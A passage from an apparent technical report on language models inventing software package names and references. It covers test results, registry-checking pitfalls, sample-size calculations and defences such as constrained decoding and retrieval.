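| Rust crates | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| Python modules | 63% | 50% |
| Java functions and classes | 33% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, accepted all 22 false npm packages and Rust crates. Its answer about one npm package included an install command, configuration options and a security tip. The models gave wrong answers to only 14% of requests with a misspelt version of a real package name. They seem to detect names that look wrong much more often than plausible names that nobody has published.

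The failure rate on mathematical and other theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. On plausible inventions such as packages, header files and compiler options, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The comparison is imperfect because the models with up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form and the larger ones did not. But two versions of gpt-oss, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, had nearly the same failure rate on plausible inventions (79% and 80%).

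These rates are much higher than the 4% to 5% that Churilov measured because the prompt supplies the false name. They measure how easily a model accepts an invented name rather than how often it produces one. The test also used only 12 npm and 10 Rust package names and included no closed commercial models. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

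In tests by Dasu and colleagues, requests framed as internal documentation failed 64% of the time, compared with 43% for those framed as coming from someone learning the language. They gave each request only one framing, so part of the gap could come from other differences between the requests. A release test should try every name with several framings, including routine instructions like those coding agents receive.

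To learn about filtering from the test, the developer should mix the false names with real but obscure ones, especially those the corpus audit found to be depleted. A model that was never trained on a package's name cannot tell it from a fake. If the model accepts real and false names equally often, training it to refuse more would also make it reject real packages. The best answer in such cases is that the model does not recognise the name and the user should check the registry.

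### Checking names against a registry

Software already exists for parts of this test. According to Dasu and colleagues, garak, a security scanner for language models, includes detectors that extract imports from generated code and compare them with saved copies of package registries. A developer could run such detectors before every release, but errors in the comparison can distort the result.

The fourth version of Churilov's study shows by how much. Earlier versions also used saved lists. When Churilov checked the names against the live registries and applied stricter rules, the count of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 to 1,098, or by 21%:

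| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that the registry would not accept | 44 |
| Status unclear | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |

The old lists predated some real packages, so those packages were mistaken for invented ones. A newer list can make an invented name look real if somebody has since registered it, so Churilov also compared dates. A name counted as absent only if two separate lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, so a temporary server fault could not make a real package look invented.

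An audit that checks package names needs a separate list of the language's standard library modules. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, leaving these modules out raised the measured hallucination rates for Python packages by 2.8 to 9.4 points, depending on the defence under test. An error that varies between conditions is worse than a constant one because it can make one defence or filter look better than another when the models invent names equally often.

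### How many answers a test needs

Small differences require large samples. Suppose one model invents 4% of the package names it mentions and another invents 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model has to produce

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

independent mentions. Churilov's models mentioned between about 0.5 and 0.9 packages per prompt, so this corresponds to roughly 8,000 to 14,000 prompts for each model. The cost is modest. All of the study's responses, about 200,000, cost an estimated $1,160.

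The mentions in a real test are not independent, because models invent some identifiers repeatedly. In Churilov's data, 104 names accounted for 42% of all invented mentions. If mentions come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many mentions as it would if they were independent. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3 and the test needs about 20,000 mentions. Using more varied prompts helps more than collecting repeated answers to the same prompts.

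An audit needs fewer mentions of rarer names if their error rates are higher and the differences between models are larger. About 1,100 mentions per model are enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 25%. A difference-in-differences estimate needs more because it combines the uncertainty of four rates. Detecting an effect of one percentage point when the rates are near 4% requires about 12,800 independent mentions for each rate, and this figure doesn't account for variation between training runs.

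### After a failed test

If the failures are concentrated among names that a cleaning step removed, the developer can restore the text by exempting install commands from a rule or using a better extractor. Adding a list of every package may achieve little, since a model could see each name too rarely to learn it. Gu and colleagues found that models learned more biographies in total when training used a random subset, so that each one appeared more often, or when it included shorter rewrites of the facts. For packages, this suggests repeating the names users are most likely to need and leaving the rest to lookups.

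The developer can train the model to abstain on names it cannot learn, using examples matched to what it has learned. The model may already show some of the uncertainty this requires. In 19% of the failures that Dasu and colleagues recorded, the model warned that the request might be impossible or the package might not exist, then wrote the code anyway. Training could teach it to give the warning without writing the code.

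New packages appear every day, so some names will always be missing from the training data. Software can check these while the model writes its answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, built a program that does so in four steps:

1. It watches the model's output and does nothing until an installation command such as `pip install` appears.
2. It compares the partly written package name with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI.
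3. It sets the probability of any token that cannot lead to a listed name to zero.
4. It lets the name end only when it matches a complete entry on the list.

One method that needs no retraining cut the rate of invented package names to zero in all five models tested. These models had 6.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and had invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages they recommended. With the method, responses took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. Other such methods left most of DeepSeek-Coder's errors in place. Its rate fell from 8.4% to 5.8% when the prompt included package information from a search, and to 7.6% when the model checked its own answer. In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of this model's inventions but made it worse at writing code.

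The program allows only listed package names, so the result of zero invented names follows from the design and does not mean that the model recommends the right package. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model writes `google-protobuf` for a library whose real package is `protobuf`. Once the model has written `google-`, the program can only lead it to another listed name with the same beginning. An invented name normally produces an error message, but this listed name would install an unrelated package without warning. The program also allows any invented name that an attacker has already registered, because that name is now on the list. The tested version covers only installation commands, so false names can still appear in import lines and dependency files.

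*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* compares more widely applicable methods on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Retrieval adds five related packages from the registry to the prompt. In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer up to five times. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The table shows the average percentage of recommended packages that did not exist, with each model weighted equally.

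| Language | No defence | Greedy decoding | Self-refinement | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| JavaScript | 23.4 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 36.1 |
| Ruby | 35.1 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 11.7 |
| Rust | 38.2 | 34.7 | 33.4 | 13.3 |

In 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, retrieval was the best method tested, but it made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The study suggests the npm search index or its settings were at fault. A developer who adds retrieval should therefore repeat the release test for each language.

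When the prompts contained false package names, retrieval or self-refinement was the best method in 29 of the 32 combinations, but neither was a reliable safeguard. In Ruby, even with the best method for each model, at least 55% of the packages it named were invented.

Checking package names against a registry does not catch invented functions inside real packages. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues looked for these and other false uses of libraries with tools that examine Python code without running it (*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, 2026). The tools caught between 14% and 85% of the errors, depending on the tool, the model and the set of tasks.

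References can go through a similar check before the user sees them. Naser proposes three stages, in which a fast text classifier rejects the most suspicious references, several models vote on the rest, and a database lookup resolves any that remain. This order saves lookups in everyday use but works poorly for a release test. The classifier uses only the text of a reference, so it could reject real but obscure papers and count them as inventions. A training data filter is most likely to have affected those papers, so the test should look up every reference.
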